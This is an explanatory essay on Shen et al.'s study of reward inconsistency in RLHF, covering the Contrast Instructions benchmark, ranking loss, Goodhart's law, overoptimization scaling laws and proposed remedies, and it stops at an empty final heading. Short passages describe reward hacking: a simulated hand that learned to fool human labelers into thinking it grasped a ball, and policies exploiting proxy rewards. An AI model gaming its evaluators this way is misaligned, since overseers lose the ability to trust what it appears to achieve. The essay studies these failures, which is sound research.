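# The Trickle-down Impact of Reward Inconsistency on RLHF: what Shen et al. measured, and what it shows about proxy rewards

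## Reward models as stand-ins for human judgment

*The Trickle-down Impact of Reward Inconsistency on RLHF* (2024), by Shen, Chen and colleagues, is a machine-learning paper about reward models, which stand in for human judges while developers train a chatbot. A reward model takes an instruction (the text a user gives the chatbot) and a response, and outputs a single score that should reflect how much people would like that response. Training then pushes the chatbot towards responses with high scores. Shen et al. claim that these scores often fail to change when they should. When two instructions look alike but call for different answers, an ordinary reward model frequently gives the higher score to the wrong pairing of instruction and response, and a chatbot trained on such scores gives less useful responses.

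The eight authors came from Johns Hopkins University, the University of Pennsylvania and Tencent AI Lab, and Lingfeng Shen and Sihao Chen did most of their work as interns at Tencent. They posted a first version in September 2023 and published the final one at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024. They introduce a benchmark, Contrast Instructions, for measuring reward inconsistency, and two methods for reducing it. To find out how inconsistency affects the resulting chatbot, they compare two chatbots that differ only in their reward model. All of this work concerns one training procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

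### The three stages of RLHF

RLHF starts from a language model that has only learned to continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the untuned version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar facts about 2009.

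The standard method for turning such a model into an assistant comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 instructions, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them.

OpenAI then had contractors rank four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 instructions. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. To make the reward model, OpenAI removed the final layer, which chooses words, from the fine-tuned language model and trained the rest to output scores that matched the rankings.

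The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, now called the policy, answers instructions from a set of about 31,000, and the reward model scores each answer. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person labels anything at this point, so the reward model's mistakes directly affect the policy's training. Developers can collect new comparisons on the improved policy, but most of OpenAI's comparisons came from the earlier, fine-tuned models.

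### The ranking loss

Shen and colleagues train their reward models with the usual ranking loss. For an instruction I, a response r⁺ that people preferred and a response r⁻ that they did not, the loss is

L = −log σ( R(I, r⁺) − R(I, r⁻) )

where R is the reward model's score, log is the natural logarithm, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training lowers the average of this loss over all the comparisons. The quantity inside the logarithm is the probability, according to the model, that a person would prefer r⁺. It comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which gives each item a hidden strength and sets its chance of winning equal to its share of the two strengths combined. If the strength is e raised to the score, the share works out to σ of the score gap.

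Suppose the preferred response scores 1.2 and the other scores 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the reward model assigns a 69% probability to a person preferring the first response. The loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the scores were swapped, that probability would be 31% and the loss about 1.17. Training adjusts the model's parameters to widen the gap when the preferred response scores higher and to reverse it when that response scores lower.

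The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would produce the same loss as any other pair with the same gap. This is why OpenAI shifted its reward model's scores to a fixed zero point before starting reinforcement learning. Both scores also belong to the same instruction, so the loss never directly compares a response's score under one instruction with its score under another.

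### The training objective and the drift penalty

In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy π is adjusted to make the following quantity as large as possible:

J = E[ R(I, r) − β log( π(r | I) / π_SFT(r | I) ) ] + γ E[ log π(r) ]

Here E is an average, π(r | I) is the probability that the policy gives response r to instruction I, and π_SFT is the fine-tuned model from the first stage. R(I, r) is the reward model's score, which pushes the policy towards responses that people would supposedly like.

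The β term penalizes the policy for moving away from the fine-tuned model. If the policy is ten times as likely as the fine-tuned model to give some response, the log ratio is about 2.3, and a β of 0.1 (chosen here for illustration) lowers that response's reward by 0.23. The average log ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the fine-tuned model. The γ term rewards the policy for still assigning high probability to text from its original training data. OpenAI added it because RLHF had made its models worse at some standard language tasks, and Shen and colleagues treat it as optional.

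Nobody expects the score to be right for every output, so OpenAI included the drift penalty to limit over-optimization. This happens when training pushes the score so far that true quality levels off or falls.

### Why the score is only a proxy

A reward model is a proxy, a measurable score that developers optimize in place of what they want. Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective", and it can fall short in at least two ways. The reward model may not match the judgments of the people whose choices it learned from, because it was trained on a limited number of comparisons and has to extrapolate to everything else. Those people's choices may also differ from what users want. OpenAI's labelers were about 40 contractors, not the customers who had written most of the instructions, and the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another only about 73%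 of the time. Labelers can also be fooled. In an early robotics experiment, a simulated hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

Goodhart's law is the usual name for the trouble that follows. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone leans on them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split the idea into four mechanisms:

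- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest scores also selects for favourable error, as happens to a basketball team that drafts on height alone (an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019)).
- Extremal: optimization moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher raises test scores by altering them.
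- Adversarial: an agent with different goals exploits the proxy, as in the story of people who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the proxy further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often the proxy and the goal differ by a very large amount. The strong form becomes more likely when such discrepancies are common enough (a "long-tailed" distribution).

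### What over-optimization looked like in 2022

The classic measurement for language models is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human labellers. They used its labels on 100,000 comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy and measured how the gold model's score changed.

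They did this in two ways: with PPO, and with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the top scorer. Under both, the gold score first rose and later fell while the policy moved further from its starting point. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gold score with these curves:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

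The constants α and β (unrelated to the penalty weight above) depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n curve, α sets how steeply the gold score first rises and β sets how quickly the curve bends down, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose that curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is a fairly demanding test.

Regressional error can't explain the fall by itself. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then a fixed share of every gain in the proxy is a gain in the gold reward. With equal variances for reward and noise, that share is half. The gold score would therefore keep rising, but more slowly than the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the extremal variant. In their example, a reward model trained on comparisons where longer answers were always better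 may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They did not expect their models to be capable of the adversarial variant, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that were.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The drift penalty acted much like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, it brought no measurable gain in gold score, though the researchers cautioned that this result could depend on their settings.

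Later work has mostly extended these findings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and examined the effect of the amount of data. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit set by the data by only about 40%. Allowing more KL divergence than the data can support brings no further gain and risks over-optimization.

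### Where learned reward models stand now

When Shen and colleagues wrote their paper, RLHF was the central part of chatbot training. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert describes it as one component among several. Much of the reinforcement learning for mathematics and code now uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), these rewards are reliable but work only when a machine can check the outcome, whereas reward models that learn from preferences apply almost anywhere but need human supervision and can be opaque.

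For tasks without a checkable answer, some developers have stopped using single-score reward models. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing them with a generative reward model, which reasons about a response and evaluates it using rubrics, or written criteria. The policy itself does the grading, and DeepSeek trains it to generate and grade responses jointly, with a small set of human annotations. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds signs of similar criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, though companies only partly document these practices. Such a grader is still a proxy for human judgment, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks but make it depend heavily on the quality of the verifier.

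### Sensitivity and invariance

Shen and colleagues study a fault that a reward model has before any policy is trained against it. They attribute the fault to "over-optimization towards the training distribution" and cite Gao and colleagues, who studied what happens when a policy is optimized heavily against a fixed reward model. But Shen and colleagues use the term for something closer to overfitting, where the reward model has learned its training comparisons too narrowly.

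The fault is a lack of sensitivity. A sensitive reward model changes its score when the meaning changes. In the paper's example, two questions ask what RAM and ROM stand for in computing. The questions differ by one letter, but "Random Access Memory" is correct only for the first, so the answer's score should differ between them.

Invariance, the opposite requirement, means that the score or ranking should stay the same when only the wording changes. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) test this property with a benchmark called *reWordBench*. In one example, they reword the instruction "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" to ask for two species that inhabit the sea. They also reword the candidate responses, and the response that ranked higher before should still rank higher.

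Earlier research on language processing mostly used "consistency" to mean invariance. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this but use the word to mean consistency with human preference, which in their tests amounts to sensitivity. Wu and colleagues call their own subject robustness and describe the work of Shen and colleagues as a complementary study of sensitivity. Neither property guarantees the other. For example, a reward model that gave every input the same score would be perfectly invariant but insensitive to any difference between inputs, such as whether they concern RAM or ROM.

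## The Contrast Instructions benchmark and why reward models score near chance

The RAM and ROM questions illustrate the fault, but measuring it takes many such pairs. Shen and colleagues collect theirs automatically from datasets of human-ranked responses and call the result Contrast Instructions. They took the idea from contrast sets, which Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2020 for testing language models on items that look alike but have different correct answers.

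### Finding the pairs

The benchmark draws on four datasets: StackExchange (questions and answers from a network of online forums), WMT (machine translation), RealSumm (news summaries) and Twitter (paraphrases of tweets). Each instruction combines a general task prompt with the specific text to work on, and comes with several responses that people have ranked.

Shen and colleagues divide each dataset into training, development and test portions, and draw the benchmark from the test portion. They use SimCSE, a model that turns each instruction into a list of numbers (an embedding), with similar lists for similar meanings. For each instruction, they retrieve another from the same dataset with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, where 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. An appendix gives 0.8 to 0.9 as an example of the range. The upper limit is meant to exclude two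 phrasings of the same request. Each instruction keeps the response that people preferred for it.

Both instructions in a pair are therefore existing ones, used unedited. The method takes little work and is easy to apply to other preference datasets, but the pairs vary a good deal. In the paper's StackExchange example, one question asks for the primary colors in subtractive color models and the other for those in additive models, so the answer depends on a single word. The RealSumm example pairs a story about a woman who lost her home on Staten Island with one about a couple in Devon who were struggling to conceive. The summaries name the people involved, so matching the names is enough to tell which summary belongs to which story. In the Twitter example, both tweets say that EJ Manuel was the first quarterback to go in the draft, so either paraphrase would nearly do for either tweet.

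### The two measures

Each test item contains two instructions, I_A and I_B, and their preferred responses, r_A and r_B. Response consistency holds the instruction fixed and compares the two responses:

C_res = (1/N) Σ 1[ R(I_A, r_A) > R(I_A, r_B) ]

Instruction consistency holds the response fixed and compares the two instructions:

C_ins = (1/N) Σ 1[ R(I_A, r_A) > R(I_B, r_A) ]

N is the number of items, and 1[…] equals 1 if the inequality inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 50% on both measures.

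Suppose a reward model gives these scores (invented for illustration) in the RAM and ROM example:

| | "Random Access Memory" | "Read-Only Memory" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What does RAM stand for? | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| What does ROM stand for? | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Response consistency compares the entries in the top row, and the model passes because 0.9 is greater than 0.6. Instruction consistency compares the entries in the first column, and the model passes again because 0.9 is greater than 0.4.

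Shen and colleagues expected reward models to do better on response consistency, because it makes the same kind of comparison as the ranking loss.

### The scores

The main reward models start from LLaMA-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned one on each dataset except StackExchange, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For StackExchange, they used a published reward model from StackLLaMA, an open project that applied RLHF to LLaMA. They also trained a multi-task model on all four datasets and repeated the single-task training with three smaller language models. The table gives averages over the four datasets, in percent.

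| | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaMA-7B, one dataset | 53.6 | 49.4 |
| LLaMA-7B, all four datasets | 53.0 | 48.8 |
| GPT-J, 6B | 51.8 | 50.2 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7B | 52.3 | 50.2 |
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| Humans without tools | 82.8 | 81.7 |
| Humans with tools | 96.3 | 96.1 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 96.0 |

Model size made almost no difference. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model did slightly better on instruction consistency than the much larger LLaMA-7B. Small adversarial edits to the responses, such as altered characters or substituted words, also misled these reward models.

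LLaMA-7B's response consistency varied by dataset, from 60.1% on Twitter and 56.4% on WMT to 50.1% on StackExchange and 47.7% on RealSumm. Shen and colleagues don't report how many pairs each dataset yielded, so it is hard to tell how much of this spread is noise. With 1,000 pairs, a model guessing at random would score within about three percentage points of 50% roughly 95% of the time.

The human scores are useful mainly as a check on the benchmark, because its pairs come from an automatic search and some might have had no right answer. The first human estimate is the majority vote of three of the paper's authors on 100 random items, without search engines or other aids. Annotators who could use search engines and translation software scored 96%, which suggests that few pairs are as ambiguous as the Twitter example seems.

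GPT-4's score supports the same conclusion, although GPT-4 had an easier task than the reward models. It saw two instruction-response pairs side by side, with a prompt to choose the one people would prefer based on the response's relevance, coherence and helpfulness. A reward model scores each pair separately and isn't told to check whether the response fits the instruction. Still, the gap of more than 40 points is too large for the format alone to explain.

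### Scoring a response without its instruction

One explanation for the low response consistency is that the reward models scored responses largely without regard to the instruction. Suppose that R(I, r) is f(r), a function of the response alone. Such a model can do well on an ordinary test, because the response people preferred often looks better whatever the instruction was. Standard reward models rank about 76% of ordinary test pairs correctly. In Contrast Instructions, each response was the one people preferred for its own instruction, and the choice of which instruction to label A is arbitrary. The function f would therefore score r_A above r_B about half the time, so the model would pass about half of the items.

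The LLaMA-7B reward model does not ignore the instruction completely. If it did, r_A would get the same score under both instructions, the strict inequality would never hold, and instruction consistency would be 0%. Its instruction consistency was 49.4%, so changing the instruction did change the score, perhaps only slightly, but the change favored the matching instruction only about half the time.

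A sum, f(r) + g(I), fits better. The first term depends on how good the response looks and the second on the instruction, but neither depends on whether the response fits the instruction. A model like this would score about 50% on both measures. The Twitter and WMT results suggest that the real models also learned a little about the match.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested more directly how much reward models use the instruction. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, they removed the question from the input of four reward models for mathematics. ("Consistency" in their title means coherence, which is not what Shen and colleagues mean by the word.) The scores and the ranking of candidate solutions changed little. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter policy wrote 16 solutions to each problem and a reward model picked one. The average accuracy over four sets of problems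 was 66.5% when the reward model had the question and 66.1% when it didn't, compared with 64.4% for the policy alone.

This looks like strong support for the instruction-blind reading, but Xu and colleagues also paired the solutions with the wrong questions, and the results of that test point the other way. With a weaker policy and a different reward model, which chose among eight solutions, they found:

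- no selection: 24.8%
- selection with the right question: 35.2%
- selection with no question: 32.2%
- selection with another problem's question: 24.0%

Removing the question preserved about 70% of the benefit of selection, while substituting a wrong question eliminated it. So this reward model does use the question when there is one. Most of the benefit remains without it, plausibly because a worked solution usually reveals what the problem was. An answer like "Random Access Memory" reveals much less about its question.

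Another test by Xu and colleagues is closer to Contrast Instructions. They replaced the numbers in a question with random ones and kept the rest of the wording, which gives two similar-looking questions with different answers. This changed the scores more than removing or swapping the question did, especially on the word problems in the GSM8K dataset. However, they measured only the size of the change, so we can't tell whether the scores fell.

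Reward models also differ in how much they use the question. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) swapped questions for two process reward models, which score a solution step by step. When the question didn't match the solution, Skywork's model typically lowered its score by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Qwen's barely changed its score. Their training may explain part of the difference. Skywork's model estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer, whereas Qwen's looks for the first wrong step, and some wrong steps are recognizable without the question.

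All of these models learned from labels of correct and incorrect mathematics, so they are indirect evidence about models trained on human preferences. But they show that a reward model can select good responses well without the question, so good performance on an ordinary test is weak evidence that a reward model checks whether a response fits the question.

### The added constant

Instruction consistency has a problem of its own, because it compares scores that the ranking loss leaves free to drift apart. Take any reward model R and add a number c(I) that depends only on the instruction:

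R′(I, r) = R(I, r) + c(I)

The constant cancels out of the score gap in the ranking loss, so R and R′ have the same loss on every comparison. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) explain this in *Poolwise* and add that R and R′ also rank the responses to any one instruction in the same order.

The policy with the highest training objective J doesn't change either. A policy chooses responses but doesn't affect which instructions it gets, so adding c(I) raises J by the same amount for every policy, namely the average of c(I) over the instructions.

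Instruction consistency can nevertheless reverse. In the table of invented scores, "Random Access Memory" gets 0.9 under its own question and 0.4 under the ROM question. Add 1.0 to every score under the ROM question:

| | "Random Access Memory" | "Read-Only Memory" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What does RAM stand for? | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| What does ROM stand for? | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The model still scores the right answer to each question higher, by the same margins as before, so response consistency is unaffected. But it now fails on instruction consistency because 0.9 is less than 1.4, even though it would lead to the same best policy as the model that passed.

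A low instruction score is therefore weak evidence of a fault that matters for RLHF. A low response score is stronger evidence, because both of its terms belong to the same instruction. If a reward model prefers "Read-Only Memory" as the answer to the RAM question, training pushes the policy towards the wrong answer. The response score of 53.6% is the more worrying of the two main results, even though it is the one slightly above chance.

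Comparing gaps instead of single scores removes the constant. In the first table, "Random Access Memory" leads by 0.3 under the RAM question and trails by 0.4 under the ROM question, a swing of 0.7. Adding 1.0 leaves the swing at 0.7. For a reward model of the form f(r) + g(I), the swing would be exactly zero, so it isolates what Shen and colleagues wanted to measure. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that several existing mismatch tests use reward gaps and so cancel shared shifts, including one in *Information-theoretic reward decomposition for generalizable RLHF* (2025) by Mao and colleagues. Every Contrast Instructions item contains the four combinations needed for this calculation, but Shen and colleagues report only the two simpler measures.

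The constant matters outside RLHF, when developers compare scores across instructions. If they score a large pool of responses to many instructions and keep the top 30% as training data, a constant can determine which instructions the kept responses come from. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried subtracting each instruction's average score, which they estimated from separately generated responses. For all six of the main reward models they tested, this made the selected responses less helpful according to human ratings, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The averages evidently contained useful information, even in the three models trained only on pairwise preferences.

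### Newer reward models and swapped instructions

The same paper has the best available evidence on whether the fault persists. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested seven more recent open reward models, six with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion. They used each model to score rated chatbot responses from the HelpSteer2 dataset, pairing each response with its own instruction and with several wrong ones.

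In one version, the wrong instructions were the four most similar ones in the dataset. The reward models scored 88% to 98% of responses higher with their own instruction than with any of these four, depending on the model and the measure of similarity. Guessing would give 20%. This is much better than anything in Shen and colleagues' results, but the wrong instructions didn't have to be very similar to the original. The validation set contains only 519 instructions, and the test sets no minimum similarity comparable to the 0.75 in Contrast Instructions. Scores dropped nearly as much on average with the most similar instructions as with random ones, which suggests that many of the selected instructions weren't very close to the original.

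Two other versions are harder. In the first, a language model wrote three related instructions for each original, all asking for something else. The original scored higher than all three for 94% to 97% of responses (guessing would give 25%), though for most models the drop in score was clearly smaller than with random instructions. In the second, the wrong instruction was a sub-question of the original, and the original scored higher for only 69% to 79% of responses in the six larger models. Part of this decline may be reasonable, because a response that answers a whole question also answers part of it.

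These comparisons are between instructions, so the added constant could distort them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski checked for this by replacing every response with the same polite, empty reply. If the original instructions had higher constants, they would still have won. Against random instructions they won about 20% of the time, which is the chance rate. Against the related instructions, five of the seven models were also at chance, while the other two preferred the original 43% and 47% of the time. A constant explains part of the result for those two, but the other models' high scores seem to come from the match between response and instruction.

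This weakens Shen and colleagues' suggestion that the standard practice of reward modeling is the cause. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small reward models from Qwen3, using the plain ranking loss on 6,667 comparisons. The model with 0.6 billion parameters scored a response higher with its own instruction than with any of four random ones for 91% of responses, and the model with 1.7 billion did so for 95%. Random instructions are easier to tell apart than the pairs in Contrast Instructions, but a model that scored the response and instruction separately, as f(r) + g(I), would have stayed near 20%. These models therefore learned much of the match between instruction and response, even though the ranking loss doesn't require it.

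That leaves several possible reasons for the near-chance scores in 2023. LLaMA-7B was an older base model, Shen and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, and the instructions in their pairs were probably more alike. Input formatting can also have a large effect. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left out the marker that ends the text, the penalty for a random wrong instruction fell from 3.16 standard deviations to 0.51 in one 8-billion-parameter model, and from 2.77 to 0.10 in the 0.6-billion-parameter one. There is no sign that Shen and colleagues made this mistake, but the same reward model can appear sensitive or almost insensitive to the instruction depending on a detail like this. Nobody seems to have run the newer models on Contrast Instructions itself, which would be the simplest way to narrow down the causes.

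## Three ways to make a reward model more consistent

Shen and colleagues propose two remedies, ConvexDA and RewardFusion, and kept both independent of the format of their benchmark, Contrast Instructions. They worried that a method built around the benchmark could raise the score without making the reward model better in general, an example of Goodhart's law. They also tried contrast tuning, which adds training examples in the benchmark's format.

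### ConvexDA

ConvexDA is a kind of data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the original examples. For each comparison in the training data, it works as follows:

1. An off-the-shelf tool replaces words in both responses with synonyms from the databases WordNet or PPDB. This produces five altered versions of the comparison, all with the original instruction and label.
2. SimCSE, the embedding model that also found the benchmark's similar instructions, turns each response into a list of 768 numbers.
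3. Principal component analysis compresses each list to two numbers while keeping as much of the variation as possible, so every version becomes a point on a plane.
4. The method finds the convex hull, the smallest convex polygon that contains all the points, and picks a version at one of its corners. That version replaces the original in training.

A corner version is one of the more extreme rewordings, so choosing it makes the language in the training data more varied without adding examples. But the hull of five points has at least three corners unless the points all lie on a line, and Shen and colleagues don't say which corner the method picks. They also don't explain how to pick one version of a comparison when its two responses have separate embeddings. They never compare the corner rule with picking one of the five versions at random, so we can't tell whether choosing a corner helps.

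ConvexDA never changes the instruction, so it mostly trains the reward model to score a response the same way when its wording changes. It includes no examples in which a small change to the instruction reverses the right answer. A model that scores the response and instruction separately, as f(r) + g(I), could fit the altered comparisons about as well as the originals. The method might still help by making the model less reliant on particular words. Synonyms can also introduce errors. For example, replacing "Access" with "Entry" gives "Random Entry Memory", which is not what RAM stands for, but the label would still mark it as the preferred answer.

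Shen and colleagues say that ConvexDA doesn't increase the overall cost of training, because the number of examples stays the same. Their own measurements on the translation dataset, WMT, appear to contradict this:

| | Relative training time | Response consistency (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No augmentation | 1.00 | 56.4 |
| Three versions, all added | 1.78 | 58.5 |
| ConvexDA with three versions | 1.54 | 58.4 |
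| Five versions, all added | 1.89 | 60.0 |
| ConvexDA with five versions | 1.80 | 59.9 |

The method appears in the chart as "SmartDA", but the caption and scores match ConvexDA. With five versions of each example, the setting used for the main results, training took 1.8 times as long as with no augmentation, only about 5% less time than adding all five versions. The times are hard to interpret, because adding five versions of every example should make the training set six times as large, yet training took less than twice as long. Shen and colleagues stopped training when performance on the development data peaked, which may partly explain this.

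### RewardFusion

RewardFusion leaves the trained reward model alone and changes how it scores new text. Given an instruction and response, it searches the training data for examples with a cosine similarity above 0.95, scores them too, and takes a weighted average:

R_fusion(I, r) = Σ sim(x) R(x) / Σ sim(x)

Here x runs over the new pair and the retrieved examples, and sim(x) is the similarity of x to the new pair, which is 1 for the pair itself.

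Suppose the reward model gives the new pair 0.2, and the search finds two examples with similarities of 0.97 and 0.96 and scores of 0.8 and 0.5. The weighted sum is 0.2 + 0.97 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.5 = 1.456, the weights add up to 2.93, and the fused score is 0.50. Because the threshold keeps every weight between 0.95 and 1, the fused score is almost a plain average, and the model's score for the new pair counts for only about a third of it.

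Averaging should reduce error if the retrieved examples deserve roughly the same score as the new pair and the model makes different mistakes on each. Lowering the threshold makes the first condition less likely to hold. In a test whose baseline matches WMT, response consistency rose from 56.4% with a threshold of 1 (no averaging) to 58.4% with 0.95. It fell to 56.2% at 0.85, about the same as without averaging, and to 52.2% at 0.75. Accuracy on the ordinary preference test also fell, from 78.0% without averaging to 73.0% at 0.75.

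This may be because the benchmark's paired instructions have similarities between 0.75 and 0.9, so a loose search can retrieve answers to the instruction that the model should distinguish from the original. In the RAM and ROM example, RewardFusion would partly average the scores for "Random Access Memory" and "Read-Only Memory", which would reduce the difference that the benchmark tests. The similarity ranges aren't exactly comparable, because RewardFusion measures the similarity of instruction and response together.

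RewardFusion adds nothing to training the reward model, but every new score requires a search, which could slow down reinforcement learning.

### Contrast tuning

For contrast tuning, Shen and colleagues build contrast examples from the training portion of each dataset and add them to the usual comparisons. One example might rank "Random Access Memory" above "Read-Only Memory" as an answer to the RAM question, and the matching example for ROM would reverse the ranking. A model of the form f(r) + g(I) can't satisfy both, because the score gap between the two responses is the same under either question. Contrast tuning therefore directly trains the model to learn which response fits which instruction, which the ordinary comparisons don't do.

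### Consistency scores and the ordinary test

The table shows averages over the four datasets for LLaMA-7B, in percent. In the ordinary test, the reward model ranks two responses to the same instruction, using comparisons held out from training.

| | Response consistency | Instruction consistency | Ordinary test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard reward model | 53.6 | 49.4 | 75.6 |
| RewardFusion | 55.6 | 53.2 | 75.9 |
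| ConvexDA | 56.5 | 53.7 | 76.1 |
| ConvexDA and RewardFusion | 57.3 | 54.1 | 76.2 |
| Contrast-tuned reward model | 64.2 | 62.9 | 76.6 |

ConvexDA and RewardFusion help a little. ConvexDA alone raised response consistency by 2.9 points, RewardFusion alone by 2.0, and the two together by 3.7, so their benefits overlap, although Shen and colleagues call them complementary. The improvement is probably real, since the combination beat the standard model on all four datasets and both measures. The combined gain in response consistency was smaller for the three smaller language models, at 1.4 to 2.2 points.

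Contrast tuning raised response consistency by 10.6 points, nearly three times as much. Shen and colleagues describe its gains as "large (but unfair)", because the model had been trained on the benchmark's format. Even so, the model fell far short of the 82.8% that people achieved without tools. On the news summaries, where matching the names would often be enough, it reached only 60.7%. A lack of suitable training examples therefore can't fully explain the low scores.

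Meanwhile, accuracy on the ordinary test rose by at most one point. The standard model scored 75.6% and the contrast-tuned model scored 76.6%, so a developer who compared them on that test might reasonably think they were almost the same. Shen and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests don't capture consistency, and suggest that the standard setup for reward modeling may need rethinking.

I think the first conclusion is right, but the flat accuracy also allows a less worrying reading.

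After supervised fine-tuning, a policy mostly answers the question it was asked, so its reward model may seldom need to reject an answer to a different question. A large gain in consistency could then make little difference to the chatbot. Finding out whether it does requires an experiment that trains a policy, not just accuracy figures.

### RRM: responses borrowed from other instructions

Later researchers have tried other ways to make a reward model's scores depend on the instruction. The method most similar to contrast tuning is a robust reward model from Google DeepMind, described in *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). It addresses artifacts, which are features such as length or formatting that don't depend on the instruction. If the preferred response is longer than the rejected one in 80% of a dataset's comparisons, a model can get 80% of them right by counting tokens.

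Their method combines each comparison with two others picked at random. This gives six responses, two written for the original instruction and four for other instructions. They form 15 pairs, one of which is the original comparison. Eight pairs contain one response written for the original instruction, which is labeled the winner. The other six contain only responses written for other instructions and are labeled ties.

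The ties are a clever addition because the model must learn to treat two responses as equal under an unrelated instruction, even though people may have clearly preferred one of them under the original instruction. A model of the form f(r) + g(I) can't do this either.

Liu and colleagues expanded a set of 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million by adding new examples, leaving out those that an ordinary reward model already handled well. They trained Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, to read two responses together and pick the better one. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gain was largest on difficult chat comparisons (51.5% to 65.6%), but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

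They also used each reward model to label responses for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without reinforcement learning. With RRM's labels, the policy's score on MT-Bench, a chatbot test graded out of 10, rose from 7.27 to 8.31. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. Much of this improvement may come from correcting a bias towards long answers, since ODIN, an earlier method that targets only length, reached 8.39 and 48.3% on the same tests. Leaving out the ties hardly changed RRM's results (8.44 and 51.7%). RRM borrows responses at random, so most of its mismatches are much easier to spot than a ROM answer to a RAM question.

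### Crome: rewriting one quality at a time

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, make harder examples with the help of a language model. In their method, Crome, Gemini 2.0 Flash identifies qualities that matter for a good answer, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites a response to improve or worsen one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome also pairs responses with an irrelevant question and labels them as ties, with the loss

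−½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

where Δ is the gap between the two scores. This loss is smallest when the gap is zero and grows as either response pulls ahead.

Crome therefore trains sensitivity and invariance together. Its rewrites vary the response, while Contrast Instructions also varies the instruction. Ties mattered more in Crome than in RRM. Versions of Crome with ties or other neutral pairs beat the version without them on both RewardBench and reWordBench, the rewording benchmark. With ties, the Crome model that compares responses in pairs beat its competitors on 21 of reWordBench's 23 transformations.

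Some of the benefit probably comes from the language model that writes the examples. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with the smaller Gemma-3-27B, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6. The updated abstract of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* also reports significant gains for policies trained with DPO.

### Recovering the instruction from the response

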